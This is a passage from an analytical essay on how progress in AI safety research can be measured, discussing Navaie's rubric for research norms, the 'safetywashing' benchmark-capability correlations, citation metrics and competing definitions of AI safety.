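The same ICLR data show why polished writing is a poor guide to quality. Among ordinary submissions, those with more complex prose got higher scores from reviewers, but among AI-assisted submissions, they got lower scores. However, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a study of health informatics papers, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality.

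A more direct approach is to check whether papers follow good research practice. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs stricter standards than the rest of machine learning because it has to show that dangerous failures will not happen. He proposes scoring papers 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met) on each of eight principles, including transparency, independent verification and a full account of uncertainty. A paper could score 2 for independent verification, for instance, if another team had successfully replicated its central claim.

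Navaie also checked ten alignment papers against five simpler yes-or-no markers:

| Marker | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

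Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. Ten papers are weak support for that, since the interval still allows for more than a quarter of papers to be independently verified, and the interval is valid only if the ten resemble a random sample. The marker also depends on what the paper itself cites, and most papers come out before anyone else could repeat the work. Navaie labelled all ten papers alone, and none came from theory. He describes the results as indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

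In the pilot, all four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, but none of the six on RLHF and interpretability did. If that pattern held more widely, growth in red-teaming would make worst-case testing more common in the field even if no researcher adopted a new practice.

Navaie applied the full rubric to eight influential papers, which he did not choose at random. A second person scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the 24 scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but his table gives the interpretability and robustness papers a 1 and the RLHF papers an average of 0.75. Neither exercise compares earlier papers with later ones, so they can't show whether research practice has improved.

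Benchmark scores might seem a better measure of progress, but a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for 71% of the variation and gave each model one capability score.
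3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of how well a chatbot meets people's preferences, had correlations of 79% and 62% with general capability. Benchmarks of general capability had an average correlation of 68% with one another, so these "alignment" tests looked much like ordinary capability tests. A company could raise its score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They propose limiting safety research to goals that are measurably distinct from general capability.

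Defenders of alignment research can reply that a capable model may still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Ren and colleagues answer that current alignment benchmarks don't capture such cases. But this criticism applies more to the benchmarks than to the research, because a training method could make a model safer even if the test used to evaluate it also measures general ability.

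Later results suggest the link varies between kinds of test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores among its first 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 added later. The correlation across all 40 was −0.16, with a wide margin of error. Among models from the same company, the correlations averaged close to zero.

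*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how benchmarks with the same label rank models, and found more consistent rankings for capability concepts than for safety concepts. One safety concept may cover several distinct properties, so the inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean the safety benchmarks are badly made. But a hundred new papers under one heading may be measuring many different things, and need not add up to progress on a single problem.

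Unlike publication counts, average citations can show whether other researchers use a topic's papers or mostly ignore them. But a mean can depend heavily on a single paper. If nine papers have 10 citations each and a tenth has 910, the mean is 100 and the median is 10. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, and a fast-growing topic produces more papers that can cite one another. Citation habits may be changing too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI tools cited work about four months newer on average.

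### The dispute over what counts as safety

Every share also depends on what counts as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This broad definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, but not everything in AI ethics, since research on legitimate power or on justice for people already harmed may have other aims.

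They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one that limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. In their view, both exclude work that clearly belongs. The first leaves out most interpretability and robustness research, which studies present-day models and applies to many kinds of harm. The second leaves out arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, which don't use engineering methods. A narrow definition can also hide causes that different harms share. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

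Their practical argument is that a field trying to reduce harm should judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Limiting the field to catastrophes would rule out some good projects in advance and exclude useful experts from policy discussions. If work on catastrophic risks really does the most good, they argue, it will still come first under the broad definition.

The best argument for a narrower field is that this last step may not hold. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Funders and reviewers may therefore favour it even when research on a rare catastrophe would prevent more expected harm, and a separate field protects that research from having to compete. Navaie's argument gives a second reason. If some failures would be irreversible, researchers who study them need stronger evidence than average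 performance can provide, and a separate field can enforce its own standards.

Both sides worry about companies misusing the label "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition would let developers talk about future catastrophes while resisting regulation of present harms. Ren and colleagues worry that a loose definition lets companies present ordinary improvements as safety work.

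The dispute affects publication counts because classifiers rely only on what researchers choose to write in a paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two papers can report similar experiments while only one presents them as relevant to future systems. A classifier with a narrow definition might count only that one.

The choice of definition can reverse a trend. *Whose Safety?* shows interpretability falling from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. If all of its ethics papers are added to the total, as a rough version of the broad definition, the share of the same interpretability papers rises instead, from about 4–5% to 17%. Counting explainability papers from the ethics class as interpretability would raise both shares and could make the rise smaller.
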